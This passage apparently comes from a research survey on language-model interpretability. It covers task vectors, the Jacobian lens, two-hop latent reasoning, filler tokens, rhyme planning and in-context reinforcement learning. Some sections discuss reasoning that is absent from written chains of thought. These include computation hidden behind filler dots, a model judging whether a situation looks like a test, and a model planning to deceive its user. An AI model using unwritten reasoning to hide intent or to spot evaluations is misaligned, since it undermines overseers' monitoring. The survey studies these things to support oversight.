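The two methods average almost the same, 0.38 and 0.39, but succeed on different tasks. Combining them often worked better. Choosing heads by patching and making vectors from the mean-field differences gave an accuracy of 0.82 on antonyms. The failure on capitals shows that the heads with the most unusual outputs don't always carry the task.

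When Adler and colleagues used the same method to inject a vector for capitals into GPT-2 small, the model named a capital city in all 120 test queries, but almost never the right one. The vector determined the kind of answer without enabling the model to find the correct one.

### Recognising a task or learning one

Examples in a prompt can help the model recognise a task it learned in training, such as giving antonyms, or teach it a new mapping, such as labelling favourable reviews "0" and unfavourable ones "1". Almost all the tasks above are of the first kind.

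Yang, Cho and Inoue (2025), in *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning via Attention*, looked for separate heads responsible for recognition and learning, but defined the terms more narrowly. For them, task recognition means finding the set of possible labels, and task learning means working out which label goes with which text. They scored each head on recognition by how much of its output lay along the labels' unembedding vectors, and on learning by how much it favoured the right label over the wrong ones, relative to its recognition score.

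The experiments used Llama 3 8B on seven classification datasets, with eight examples in each prompt. Removing the top 3% of recognition heads reduced the share of answers that were valid labels from nearly 100% to about 20%. Removing the top learning heads reduced that share by only about 10%, but lowered accuracy by about 30%. When the letters of the example texts were scrambled, leaving no meaningful mapping to learn, removing the learning heads had little effect, while removing the recognition heads still greatly reduced performance.

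Vectors built from the recognition heads restored most of the accuracy on classification prompts without examples. Vectors from the learning heads helped less there but worked better for writing positive or negative film reviews, a task with no fixed set of answers.

This is convincing evidence that the two functions are separable, but it doesn't distinguish what the model already knew from what it learned from the prompt. For example, the model can only find out from the prompt that the labels are "0" and "1", yet doing so counts as recognition here. Choosing "positive" for a favourable review counts as learning, even though the model probably knew that connection from training.

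When a task is familiar, the model's weights already contain most of the knowledge it needs, such as the opposite of "salty", and the vector selects which knowledge to use. Someone with only the weights might therefore predict many of the answers once they knew the task, although all the researchers mentioned above found their vectors by running the model. If the mapping is new, the weights can contain at most a procedure for learning it, and the answers depend on the prompt.

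## Reasoning steps that are never written down

Given the words "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", Claude Sonnet 4.5 continues with "8". It learned in training that spiders spin webs and that spiders have eight legs, but the word "spider" is in neither the prompt nor the answer. The model may have identified the spider and then recalled its number of legs, or it may have a shortcut that leads from "legs" and "webs" straight to "8". A task vector doesn't show which happened, because it encodes the type of question and not the animal.

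In July 2026, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic introduced the Jacobian lens in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. The tool turns an activation into a list of words, which can help researchers find reasoning steps the model doesn't write down. They can also use it to replace one concept in the activations with another and see whether the answer changes.

### From an activation to a list of words

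An older tool, the logit lens, multiplies a middle-layer activation by the unembedding matrix, as if that layer were the last. This works fairly well in late layers, but earlier layers may encode the same concept in a different direction, a difference the Jacobian lens corrects for.

Let h be the residual stream vector at layer ℓ and position t. A small change to h also changes the final-layer vector at that position and at every later one. The Jacobian is the matrix of derivatives that describes these effects. Gurnee and colleagues averaged it over positions and over 1,000 prompts:

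J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t, for all t′ ≥ t.

To read an activation, they multiply it by this matrix and then by the unembedding matrix W_U:

lens(h) = softmax(W_U norm(J_ℓ h)).

Here norm is the rescaling the model applies before the unembedding. If J_ℓ is the identity matrix, the formula gives the logit lens.

The averaging keeps the effect of a concept's activation that is shared across texts and mostly removes the effects specific to one prompt. In the web prompt, a stronger "spider" activation presumably makes "8" more likely, and in a story about an attic it would have other effects. Across many texts, the shared effect is to make the model more likely to produce the word "spider" at some point. The lens can therefore identify a concept that the model could put into words but isn't about to mention.

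In the web prompt, "spider" appeared in the readout at middle layers. In longer calculations, several steps appeared in order. When Claude Opus 4.5 completed "( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =", the number 21 reached the top of the readout first, then 42 about 8% of the network's depth later, and 49 only in the final layers. As with a probe, finding intermediate steps in the readout doesn't show that the model uses them.

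### Replacing the spider with an ant

Each token has its own lens vector, a row of the matrix W_U J_ℓ. To swap two concepts, the researchers measure how much of each concept's vector the activation contains, exchange the two amounts, and leave the rest of the activation unchanged.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the lens vector for "spider" is (1, 0, 0), the one for "ant" is (0, 1, 0), and the activation is (5, 1, 7). The swap turns this into (1, 5, 7). Real lens vectors are not at right angles, so the general formula is

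h_new = h + V(σ(c) − c), with c = V†h.

The columns of V are the two lens vectors. Its pseudoinverse, V†, gives the amount of each vector, even when the two overlap, and σ swaps those amounts.

When Gurnee and colleagues swapped "spider" for "ant" at every token position, the model's answer changed from "8" to "6". They then tried 50 two-hop prompts, in which the model must work out one unstated fact to reach another, and picked each replacement at random from the same category. They counted a swap as a success if the answer that fitted the replacement became the model's most probable next token. Swaps succeeded in 54% of trials on Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. They also used this kind of swap to change a planned rhyme and a reward-driven choice.

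These success rates are high for an intervention on a word that the model never produces, but they leave a large minority of failures. Poor lens vectors may cause some of these. In another test, the researchers replaced one country, month, animal or number word with another across 16 types of question. Only 76 of 192 swaps worked, rising to 101 at double strength. Countries swapped most reliably and number words poorly, and swaps tended to fail when the original concept was weak in the readout before the swap. The model may calculate with small numbers in some other way, or it may represent them in directions that don't match the lens vectors.

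### Does the spider vector already contain an eight?

A swap could also succeed without the model looking up how many legs the animal has. If the lens vector for "spider" overlapped with the one for "8", and the vector for "ant" with the one for "6", swapping the animal vectors would partly swap the answers too.

To test this, the researchers swapped either the intermediate concepts or the answers over different ranges of layers. If the animal vectors worked only by carrying the answers, both swaps should take effect at the same depth. The intermediate swaps took effect about 17% earlier, which suggests that the model used the animal before it had computed the number.

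*A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, a public review that Anthropic requested from an outside researcher, starts from the view that a model must store intermediate results somewhere if it does several steps of computation in one pass. But a model asked for the capital of the country that makes champagne might reach Paris without ever identifying France, by combining a general association with French things and the request for a capital. The reviewer thinks this is unlikely, because swapping the country and swapping the capital should then work about equally well at the same layers, and in Claude they didn't. When the reviewer's team repeated the experiments on a Qwen model with 27 billion parameters, however, the two swaps were about equally effective on some prompts. The evidence for a real intermediate step is therefore good for Claude on average, but weaker for any particular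 question in another model.

### How much of the concept the lens captures

The lens vectors might be just one of several equally good ways to change which animal the model uses in its reasoning. To test this, the researchers made another vector for each intermediate concept without using the lens. They averaged the activations from prompts that implied the concept in different ways, then subtracted the average for all the concepts.

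They then split each of these vectors into two parts. The first was the best approximation they could build by adding up 25 lens vectors with positive coefficients, and the second was the remainder. They call the set of activations that can be built this way the J-space, or lens space. Without a limit on the number of lens vectors, these sums could reproduce almost any activation, because there are more tokens than dimensions in the residual stream. The boundary of the J-space therefore depends partly on the limit they chose.

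The part inside the lens space accounted for only 10–15% of the variance, but it produced most of the effect in a test on 90 two-hop prompts.

| What the researchers swapped | Answers that changed to fit |
|---|---|
| The two words' lens vectors | 60% |
| The part of the concept inside the lens space | 61% |
| The part outside | 28% |
| The part outside, with the concept's lens coordinates held at their original values | 6% |

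The last row helps explain the row above it, where swapping the part outside the lens space sometimes changed the answer. Later layers used that part to rebuild the new concept inside the lens space, and when the researchers prevented this, the effect nearly disappeared. This is strong evidence that the lens finds the part of the representation that matters for two-hop questions, but other decisions may depend on a different part.

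### Decisions that the swaps don't change

A model that continues a text with short, even lines has to decide where to break each one, so it needs to track roughly how many characters it has used. Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 eleven such passages and replaced every count in the forties with the matching count in the sixties. The table shows one passage.

| Task | Normal result | After the swap |
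|---|---|---|
| Continue the text | Breaks near the right column | Breaks in the same place |
| Give the length of a line | "46" | "65" |
| Give the first letter of that number | "F" | "S" |

The swap changed what the model reported about the line's length but not where it broke the line. When the model was only continuing the text, the lens showed almost no numbers. The model must have had some representation of the length, since it broke its lines in sensible places, but the lens did not show the representation behind that decision, and the swap did not change it.

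A word may also appear in the readout without influencing what the model is doing. In another experiment, the model read Spanish passages, and "Spanish" appeared in the readout about equally often whatever the task. After a swap to French, the model named the language as French, and when asked for a famous author in that language, it gave Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish and still detected an inserted French sentence.

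In a broader test, researchers removed the ten strongest lens vectors at each position, except those for words the model was about to say. When they did this over the widest range of layers, accuracy fell to nearly zero on two-hop questions but was essentially unchanged on sentiment classification and multiple-choice knowledge questions. Accuracy on math word problems fell much less when the model could write out its working. The researchers suggest this is because written steps replace some of what the model would otherwise have to hold in its activations.

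The researchers describe the difference as flexible versus automatic processing. This fits their examples, but they also suggest defining a task as automatic if it doesn't need the lens space, which would make it true by definition that automatic tasks don't need it. They acknowledge that they can't predict which kind of processing a new task will use.

### Knowing the words but not who did what

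Even when the lens shows the right concepts, it may not show how those concepts relate. A plan by the model to deceive its user involves the same concepts as a plan by the user to deceive the model. Gurnee and colleagues left open whether the lens space distinguishes cases like these.

*A Bag of Concepts?* (Dawlah, McMillin et al., 2026) tested this on three open models with 12 to 27 billion parameters. The test sentences varied which of two people did something to the other. They also varied word order and grammar so that position alone wouldn't give the answer. A linear probe on the full residual stream identified each person's role almost perfectly. On the part inside the lens space, the probe's accuracy was close to chance and lower than on a random subspace of the same size.

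The researchers also added vectors meant to represent the roles. In two of the models, this changed which person the model named, but it didn't change the underlying assignment of roles any more than control vectors did. Removing the ten strongest lens directions specifically damaged the handling of roles in only one model. In these models, the lens seems to capture concepts but much less of the relations between them. Those relations could matter most when a choice depends on who is deceiving whom.

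Dawlah and colleagues got the same result with a variant called the R-lens, which accumulates less error when calculating the averaged derivatives. According to *R-lens making J-lens more faithful on early layers*, the R-lens finds unspoken intermediates more often than the original in larger models, but not in the smallest ones. Both can identify only single-token concepts, so "prompt injection" has to appear as two separate words.

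### What happened when other people tried the lens

The reviewer's team reproduced several of the main results on their Qwen model with a lens built from only 25 prompts. The reviewer was convinced that models have some kind of working memory for intermediate results, and that the lens gives useful but approximate access to it. They recommend the lens more for suggesting explanations of a model's behaviour than for confirming them.

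In an independent test on GPT-2, the Jacobian lens was worse than the logit lens at recovering the model's next token in all 11 layers tested in GPT-2 small, and in 22 of 23 in GPT-2 medium. It was also worse at predicting tokens further ahead, which should have been its strength. Using 150 text sequences instead of 30 to build the lens didn't help.

This is a reason to doubt that the lens works on every model, but it has little bearing on the spider experiment. The test included no swaps, and it measured how well the lens predicted the text, not whether the lens could find an unspoken step. GPT-2 is also much smaller than the Claude models, and the logit lens is known to work unusually well on it.

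### How much reasoning fits without written steps

Two-hop questions are easy for people, so they don't show how far unwritten reasoning can go. Ward, Gould and Woodruff estimated this limit by comparing models with people in *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* ("CoT" is short for chain of thought). They tested 14 models, from GPT-2 in 2019 to GPT-5.5 in 2026, on 43 benchmarks without letting them write any reasoning before answering.

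For each model, they fitted an S-shaped curve to its success rate against the logarithm of the time a person needs. The time horizon is the time at which the curve crosses 50%. For example, if the curve passes through 80% for one-minute questions and 20% for nine-minute ones, it crosses 50% at three minutes, which is halfway between one and nine on a logarithmic scale.

GPT-5.5 had a horizon of about three minutes. The horizon has doubled every 373 days, with a 95% confidence interval of 167 to 691 days. If this trend continued, the horizon would reach about 7 minutes by 2028 and 25 minutes by 2030. An earlier study found a doubling time of 182 days on software tasks where models can write out their reasoning. The two trends were similar until GPT-4, and Ward and colleagues attribute most of the progress since then to written reasoning.

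The three-minute figure is rough. Ward and colleagues had measured human times for only some questions and used estimates by Claude Opus 4.7 for many others. Using only the measured times gives a similar doubling time, 349 days, but a wider interval of 166 to 1,883 days. Some questions also test recall, so a model may answer in one step what takes a person several minutes to work out. However, the researchers consider their estimate a lower bound, because reasoning models aren't used to answering immediately and might do better with different prompts.

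The estimate also measures what models can do without writing, not how often they conceal anything. Ward and colleagues think three minutes might be enough to decide whether to follow an instruction or to judge whether a situation looks like a test, but probably not enough for complex long-term plans.

### More room to compute

Adding filler tokens to a prompt can sometimes improve a model's answers even when the model writes no reasoning. These tokens can be dots or the numbers from 1 to 100, in the same order for every question, so they carry no information about the answer.

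*Let's Think Dot by Dot* (2024) showed that extra tokens can help a model solve some problems, whatever the tokens are. At that time, small transformers needed special training to use them, and an earlier test on a commercial language model had found no benefit. More recent models can often use them without being trained to.

In *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026) tested 13 models on arithmetic problems with five to seven nested operations and on multiplying four-digit numbers. The models received ten solved examples and had to answer immediately, with or without the numbers from 1 to 100 as filler.

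| Model | Arithmetic, no filler | Arithmetic, filler | Multiplication, no filler | Multiplication, filler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 45.8% | 57.0% | 71.8% | 81.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 51.0% | 61.7% | 96.0% | 97.0% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 34.5% | 32.7% | 70.6% | 77.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.8% | 99.9% | 98.5% | 100.0% |

GPT-5.5 had almost no room to improve on these problems, so they can't show whether filler helps it. Its provider also doesn't let researchers place filler directly in the model's answer, and this restriction may have biased the model's results.

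Filler can also help with a choice that depends on an unwritten calculation. The researchers told Opus 4.5 to multiply two numbers but answer "N/A" if the result was odd. It followed this rule in 33.5% of the relevant cases without filler and 44.5% with it, and its accuracy on the other multiplications didn't drop. Because the rule came from the prompt, the experiment shows that the model is able to make such a choice but doesn't show that it has a hidden motive.

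The simplest explanation is that filler gives the model more positions at which to compute, since every layer processes the filler tokens too. A model can look up one fact at one dot and another fact at a later dot, and attention can then bring both to the answer. Filler doesn't add layers, though, and information moves only from earlier layers to later ones, so the number of layers still limits the longest chain of dependent steps. A written chain of thought can get around this limit because each intermediate result becomes a token that the model processes from the first layer.

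*Reading Between the Dots* (Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks, 2026) found good evidence for this explanation in two large open models. On systems of equations, filler raised DeepSeek V3's accuracy from 31% to 61% and Kimi K2's from 18% to 36%. Filler before the question didn't help, which makes sense if the model has to read the question before it can use the extra positions.

They also gave the models questions such as "What is the atomic number of tungsten plus the atomic number of carbon?" In DeepSeek V3, the logit lens tended to show the first number at early dots, the second at later dots, and the sum in the last layers just before the answer. When the model got the answer wrong, both numbers usually still appeared but the sum did not, so the model had recalled the facts but failed to add them.

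To test whether the model used these values, the researchers copied only the filler positions' part of the key-value cache from a first question into a second. In one experiment, the two questions required different facts but added the same number. After the transplant, the first question's answer rose from about 96th to 11th in the model's ranking of possible answers to the second, but the model gave it as its answer only 13% of the time. So the cached values at the filler positions affect the answer but usually don't determine it alone, perhaps because the model still has access to the text of the second question.

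In another test, transplanting only the 12 positions where the first number was readable produced 93% of the full effect on the ranking, while transplanting the other 41 did little. This supports the idea that different dots hold different parts of the calculation.

Computation at the filler positions doesn't fully explain the effect of filler in every model. Baherwani and colleagues prevented the filler in one Qwen model from attending to anything before it, and filler still helped with multiplication when the prompt contained no solved examples. The model couldn't have been working on the question at the filler positions, because those positions had no access to it. The filler may instead have changed how the model distributed its attention. In another Qwen model, filler made of lists of animals or colours reduced accuracy to nearly zero because the model stopped giving short answers.

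The activations behind filler dots may be quite readable even when the dots themselves reveal nothing to a reader. Brauer and colleagues used the logit lens to collect the words suggested across all the filler positions, then gave the top 50 to a second language model to interpret. The second model saw neither the question nor the answer, but it identified the intermediate values 82–94% of the time on questions that the first had answered correctly. The intermediate step was always a number or a name, which is easier to decode than a goal or an intention would be.

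Someone with only Claude's weights might have found the separate facts about spiders, but to predict the answer they would also need to know that the model combines those facts in a single pass. The Jacobian lens doesn't show that this can be done from the weights alone, because building the lens requires running the model on other texts. Once Gurnee and colleagues had the lens vectors, they could use the weights to identify attention heads that copy these vectors between positions, but they still needed the web prompt to find "spider" and a swap to show that it mattered.

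## Choosing a rhyme before writing the line

In the web prompt, the model used "spider", a word it didn't write, to choose the next token. In a rhyming poem, it may have to choose a word several tokens before writing it. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it," Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model from 2024, continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit".

The model could have improvised, writing a plausible line and finding a rhyme only when it reached the last word, or it could have planned, picking "rabbit" first and then writing a line that led there. The couplet alone doesn't show which, because improvising could have produced the same words.

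### What counts as a plan

It isn't enough that a probe can read a later word from the activations. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, give the example of a model that always outputs 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe could predict many of its future tokens, but the task requires no planning. They say that a model plans only if it has an internal representation that meets two conditions:

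1. **Forward planning:** the representation causes the model to produce a particular word or concept at least two tokens later.
2. **Backward planning:** it also causes the model to write something beforehand that prepares for that word.

For example, a model that has read "The capital of Texas" may already represent "Austin", and removing that representation may stop it from naming the city. But the next word would be "is" whatever the capital was, so this would be forward planning without backward planning.

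### "Rabbit" and "habit"

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, studied the carrot couplet with attribution graphs, which trace how a model gets from one prompt to one output. Because individual neurons are hard to interpret, the researchers first trained a more readable substitute for the MLPs, called a transcoder. A basic transcoder turns an MLP's input h into a list of features z, and then approximates the MLP's output from those features:

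z = f(W_enc h + b_enc), output ≈ W_dec z + b_dec.

Training keeps most features at zero on any given input, which encourages each one to represent a single recognisable concept. The version for Haiku had 30 million features and worked across layers. With the transcoder in place, the researchers build a graph as follows:

1. Run the prompt and record the active features, along with an error term for whatever the transcoder fails to reproduce.
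2. Fix the attention patterns at their values from the original run, and calculate how much each feature directly increases or decreases each later one.
3. Trace back from the output word, discard the features and connections that contribute little, and group the rest by meaning.

The graph describes the substitute model, so the researchers check it by intervening in the real one. The graph also doesn't show why an attention head attended where it did. Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from these graphs for about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

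The graph for "rabbit" led back to the newline token between the two lines. At that token, before the model had written any of the second line, features for the sound of "it" activated features for "rabbit" and "habit". The researchers had expected the model to improvise. A separate graph for the word "like" contained the same "rabbit" features, which activated features for comparisons such as "like a".

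When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", the model wrote about "a powerful habit" instead, so both the ending and the words before it changed. They also suppressed both candidates and injected "green" at one token at a time, which affected the last word only when they did it at the newline.

In a random sample of 25 poems, injecting "rabbit" or "green" made the line end with that word 70% of the time. With "green" injected, the model followed "The silver moon casts its gentle light," with "Upon the meadow's verdant green", which makes sense but no longer rhymes. The 70% measures how often the model wrote towards a word that researchers supplied, which may differ from how often it plans by itself. The researchers found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they investigated. The transcoder may have missed some of these features, or the model may not always plan.

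*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* reports a similar result from a newer Claude model, using the Jacobian lens. After the line "The soldier marched into the night," the lens showed "fight" before the model began the second line, which it completed as "Prepared to face the coming fight." When the researchers swapped "fight" for "light", the line ended in "morning light" instead. The swap changed "coming" to "morning", so it affected more than the choice of the final word. This is only one couplet, and because the researchers made the swap at every position, the result doesn't show where the model held the plan.

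### A smaller model improvises

Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, developed a procedure for telling planning from improvisation on many tasks. They broke down the activations of Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, into features with sparse autoencoders, which are similar to transcoders. A feature counts as planning if it passes two tests:

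1. The logit lens puts the later word among the top tokens for the feature's direction.
2. Subtracting the feature early on changes the next token and at least one token in between, and removes the later word from the output.

Given the carrot line, Gemma wrote "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit." No features passed both tests at any point in the line. Some features represented sounds and others compulsion, as in "had to grab". The features for "habit" mattered only at the last step. Gemma seems to have improvised the rhyme rather than planning it as Haiku did.

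On 60 short programming problems that Gemma could solve, the procedure found planning in 13 and improvisation in 11, and left the rest unclassified. In one problem, the program had to sort pairs by their second element, which has index 1 in Python. The model wrote a comma partway through the sorting command, leaving room for an instruction that would contain the "1". When the researchers suppressed features for "1", the model closed the bracket instead, omitting the instruction.

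However, the procedure may identify plans where there are none. In a problem about tetrahedral numbers, it traced the plan for a "2" in the formula back to the first layer, at the word "find" in the task description. The task was presumably to find a tetrahedral number. If so, the model hadn't yet reached the words that specify what to find, and couldn't have been planning the formula. Subtracting the feature may have changed the answer by interfering with how the model processed the problem.

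The researchers also tested a version of Gemma without instruction tuning, the training that teaches a model to follow instructions. This version solved all 11 improvised problems but only 7 of the 13 planned ones. It still planned, but sometimes towards the wrong token.

### "An" before "accountant"

Hanna and Ameisen tested a much shorter plan in five Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. The sentence "Someone who handles financial records is" should continue with "an accountant", so the model must choose an article that fits a noun it hasn't written yet. When "a" was correct, all five models chose it over 80% of the time. Only the largest did as well when "an" was correct, and the two smallest always chose "a".

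The attribution graphs contained features for "accountant" that activated other features promoting "an". Setting such planning features to zero made the models worse at choosing "an". Multiplying them by five on questions the models had got wrong improved accuracy considerably, even in the models with 4 and 8 billion parameters. Neither change had much effect when the answer was "a", probably because the models choose "a" by default.

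When the researchers froze all the other features, so that the planning features could affect the output only directly, boosting the planning features did harm as often as good. In a separate test, steering with the planning features often made the models write the planned noun but seldom the matching article. So representing "accountant" doesn't automatically produce "an", because the model also needs the intermediate features that select an article.

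Results on couplets were weaker. The 14-billion-parameter model rhymed about 60% of the time. Near the end of the second line, it tended to attend back to the end of the first and retrieve the sound it had to match, which is close to improvisation. When the researchers suppressed the features for that sound at the end of the first line and boosted those for another sound, up to about 40% of second lines in the larger models ended with the new rhyme, which is evidence of forward planning.

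To test for backward planning, they removed the last word from these lines and had the models finish them again, still steered towards the new rhyme. If the models had chosen the earlier words to fit that rhyme, they should have found it more often than when finishing the original lines. They found it about equally often in both cases. A few couplets did show planning over a short phrase. In one, a feature for "night" became active before the model wrote "in the night".

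### Which token holds the rhyme?

Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the plan?*, found more planning with a simpler method. They averaged the activations for first lines with one rhyme, subtracted the average for another, and added 1.5 times the difference at a single token. In most of the 23 open models they tested, which had 1 to 32 billion parameters, this steering produced the new rhyme about as often as the model normally rhymed. It also changed the words before the rhyme. After a line ending in "wing", a Gemma 2 model with 9 billion parameters wrote "Soaring above where true joy will sing", but when steered towards "-ight" it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light".

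Maar and colleagues then removed both the first line and the last word, and had each model complete what was left. All the models produced the intended rhyme more often than chance, and lines written under steering favoured the new rhyme about as strongly as ordinary lines favoured the original one. This is better evidence of backward planning than Hanna and Ameisen found. Hanna and Ameisen kept the steering on while the model finished the line, which could have hidden a small contribution from the earlier words.

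But in most of these models, steering worked well only on the last word of the first line. Changing that word's activation is much like changing the word in the prompt, so the effect doesn't show that the model had already chosen an ending. A plan at the newline would be more interesting because the newline has no sound of its own.

*Where's the Plan?* (Ma and Rui, 2026) compared the newline with the first word of the new line in 14 models, first by training probes at each position to predict the rhyming word. In the largest model of each family, the newline probe did clearly better, so information about the rhyme was concentrated there before the model started writing the line.

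They then patched activations between first lines that differed only in their last word, such as "fright" and "fear". The table shows how often the second line rhymed with the other prompt's word when they patched every layer at one position.

| Model | Patch at last word | Patch at newline |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 1% | 7% |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 15% | 2% |
| Qwen3 4B | 42% | 7% |
| Qwen3 8B | 53% | 2% |
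| Qwen3 14B | 63% | 7% |
| Qwen3 32B | 76% | 1% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 37% | 1% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 78% | 0% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 85% | 67% |
| Llama 3 1B | 59% | 2% |
| Llama 3 3B | 87% | 0% |
| Llama 3 8B | 79% | 0% |
| Llama 3 70B | 75% | 2% |

Only the largest Gemma model clearly used the rhyme information at the newline. In the largest Qwen and Llama models, a probe could read the rhyme there, but patching that position had almost no effect. The newline may have picked up information from the word before it that the model never used. These models could still be planning, since they could attend to the last word of the first line throughout the second.

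When Ma and Rui patched the big Gemma model one layer at a time, the rhyme depended on the last word in the early layers and on the newline from around layer 30. The best single-layer patch at the newline changed the rhyme 63% of the time. Patching five attention heads that carry information from the last word to the newline changed it 57% of the time, while no single head had a measurable effect. The experiment used only five pairs of lines, so the rates are uncertain (48% to 78% for the best layer). But steering gave similar results, and Maar and colleagues also found strong newline effects only in this model and the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2. Size alone can't explain why some models show these effects and others don't, because the 70-billion-parameter Llama model lacks them.

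Jacopin (2026), in *Planning or Improvisation?*, tried to reproduce the Haiku result in four open models with 0.6 to 2.6 billion parameters. Injecting features for a rhyming word had an effect only at or next to the end of the prompt, just before the rhyme was due. Random features also had their largest effects there, so the location is weak evidence about whether the models plan.

Jacopin also injected a word at the newline and let the models write the whole line. The models began 703 of 720 lines with the injected word, and the rhyme at the end didn't change. The features may have meant "write this word now" rather than "end with this word". A second test avoided that problem by replacing the entire activation at the newline, in every layer, with one from a poem with a different rhyme. The new rhyme appeared in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 without the patch. This is good evidence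 that these models don't keep a rhyme plan at the newline. Jacopin thinks it limits how far the Haiku result generalises but doesn't refute it.

### How far ahead models look

Rhymes are unusual because the reader can tell roughly where they will fall. On ordinary text, Ma and Rui's probes became less accurate with each token further ahead, and at eight tokens they did no better than guessing from word frequencies. *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?* (2026) reports a similar limit in chains of thought. Only for the next two tokens did a probe's top five guesses include the right token more than half the time.

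Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Planning in Language Models*, avoided training probes to predict particular tokens. They trained small language models, compressed their activations into a limited set of codes, and measured the mutual information between the code A for the prompt and the code B for the activations that determine a later token:

I(A; B) = Σ p(a, b) log( p(a, b) / (p(a) p(b)) ).

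This is zero if the two codes are independent. If each code had two equally likely values and they always matched, it would be one bit.

On sequences from an artificial grammar, the activations contained about a fifth as much information about a token ten places further on as about the next one. In a path-finding task, the models read a shuffled list of connections and had to write a route from a start node to a goal. On short routes with two intermediate stops, though, the prompt's activations contained more information about the second stop than about the first, as if the model worked backwards from the goal.

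Each graph had two correct routes and a decoy. With ordinary next-token training, the activations contained 7.6 times as much information about the untaken correct route as about the decoy. On longer routes, the ratio fell to 1.45. The models seem to look further ahead when a task requires it, and to retain some information about alternatives. But mutual information, like a probe's accuracy, is only correlational evidence.

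### The plan and the machinery behind it

Nobody has yet found a complete planning mechanism by reading a language model's weights. Researchers have identified some of the stored components that carry out plans, but they did so by running the models. In the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2, Maar and colleagues found two heads that carry the rhyme from the end of the first line to later words. In four couplets, patching just these heads reproduced 59% to 93% of the effect of steering. *I Have No Mouth, and I Must Rhyme* (2025) describes a head in Llama 3.2 that moves information about a word's sound to the end of the prompt. When this head and two similar ones were removed, the model produced no correct rhymes on the test task.

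Researchers have found more in the weights themselves by studying the choice between "a" and "an". Kim and Lee (2026), in *How Do Language Models Represent and Use Phonological Information for Allomorph Selection?*, examined the table of token vectors in three small models. They trained a classifier to separate words that start with a vowel sound from words that start with a consonant sound, using only words whose spelling matches their sound. The classifier then got almost all the exceptions right, such as "hour" and "university", including all 41 in the Llama model. When they removed the single direction the classifier used, a new classifier did no better than chance.

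Kim and Lee also gave the models made-up tokens that differed only along this direction, and the models' preference shifted from "a" to "an" accordingly. The weights therefore contain the information about how each word begins. To choose the article, the model combines this information with its prediction of the word after the article, which is in the activations.

Someone with only the weights might predict that a model will write "an" when it is about to name an accountant, but they couldn't predict "rabbit" without the line about the carrot. No one has shown that the weights alone are enough to tell whether a model will plan its rhyme or improvise it. Haiku and Gemma both produced a rhyme for "grab it", and researchers had to run each model and intervene in its activations to discover that the two models did so differently.

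## Learning from reward within a prompt

A prompt can list past choices and the reward each one earned, so that the best next choice depends on the whole record. If a model chooses better as the record grows, it has formed something like a policy at run time, with no change to its weights. Researchers call this in-context reinforcement learning. Ordinary reinforcement learning changes the weights to make actions that earned high rewards more likely.

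### Networks that go on learning with fixed weights

*From Memories to Maps* (Fang and Rajan, 2025) traces the idea to work from 2016 that used reinforcement learning to train recurrent networks. A recurrent network reads its input one step at a time and carries a vector of activations, called the hidden state, from each step to the next.

A typical task is the bandit problem, a choice between slot machines with unknown payout rates. The rates change from one problem to the next, so always choosing the same machine doesn't work. The network's input included its previous actions and rewards. After training, the network could try the machines in a new problem and settle on the best one, even though its weights no longer changed.

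*Matt Botvinick on the spontaneous emergence of learning*, a 2020 post on the forum LessWrong, describes a 2018 DeepMind paper on this effect. Botvinick, the company's director of neuroscience research, thought a second learning algorithm would emerge whenever reinforcement learning trained a system with memory on a series of similar tasks. Some readers took this as evidence that mesa-optimization was likely.

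The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah objected that the result followed from basic theory. A player who can't see which machine pays best has to rely on past results, so any good policy for this task must depend on its history. He accepted that people could reasonably call this either a separate learning algorithm or a response to observations. Another commenter suggested that the network might follow a simple heuristic that involves no search over possible actions, such as choosing at random 10% of the time and otherwise picking whichever option had paid best over the last ten steps. Someone replied that such a heuristic would need only one unit to track the winner, whereas the researchers had seen many units fluctuate, as if the network were keeping the statistics needed for a near-optimal strategy.

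Good results alone can't settle this. The DeepMind researchers looked inside their network and found units that seemed to encode each option's expected value, but this evidence was correlational.

### Temporal-difference error

Many reinforcement-learning algorithms keep an estimate Q(s, a) of the total future reward from taking action a in state s. After each action, they compare this estimate with what happened:

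δ = r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

Here r is the reward, s′ is the next state, and the maximum is over the actions available there. The discount γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The difference δ is the temporal-difference (TD) error, and the algorithm moves its estimate by a fraction α of it, called the learning rate:

new Q(s, a) = Q(s, a) + αδ.

If the estimate is 0.5, the reward is 1 and there is no later state, the error is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. With a learning rate of 0.1, the new estimate is 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.55.

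Now suppose an earlier action, with a value of 0.4, leads to this state but earns no reward itself. If γ is 0.9 and the best value available in the state is 0.55, the earlier action's error is 0 + 0.9 × 0.55 − 0.4 = 0.095. The action's value rises to 0.4095, so it gets some credit for the reward it made possible.

### Features in Llama that follow these errors

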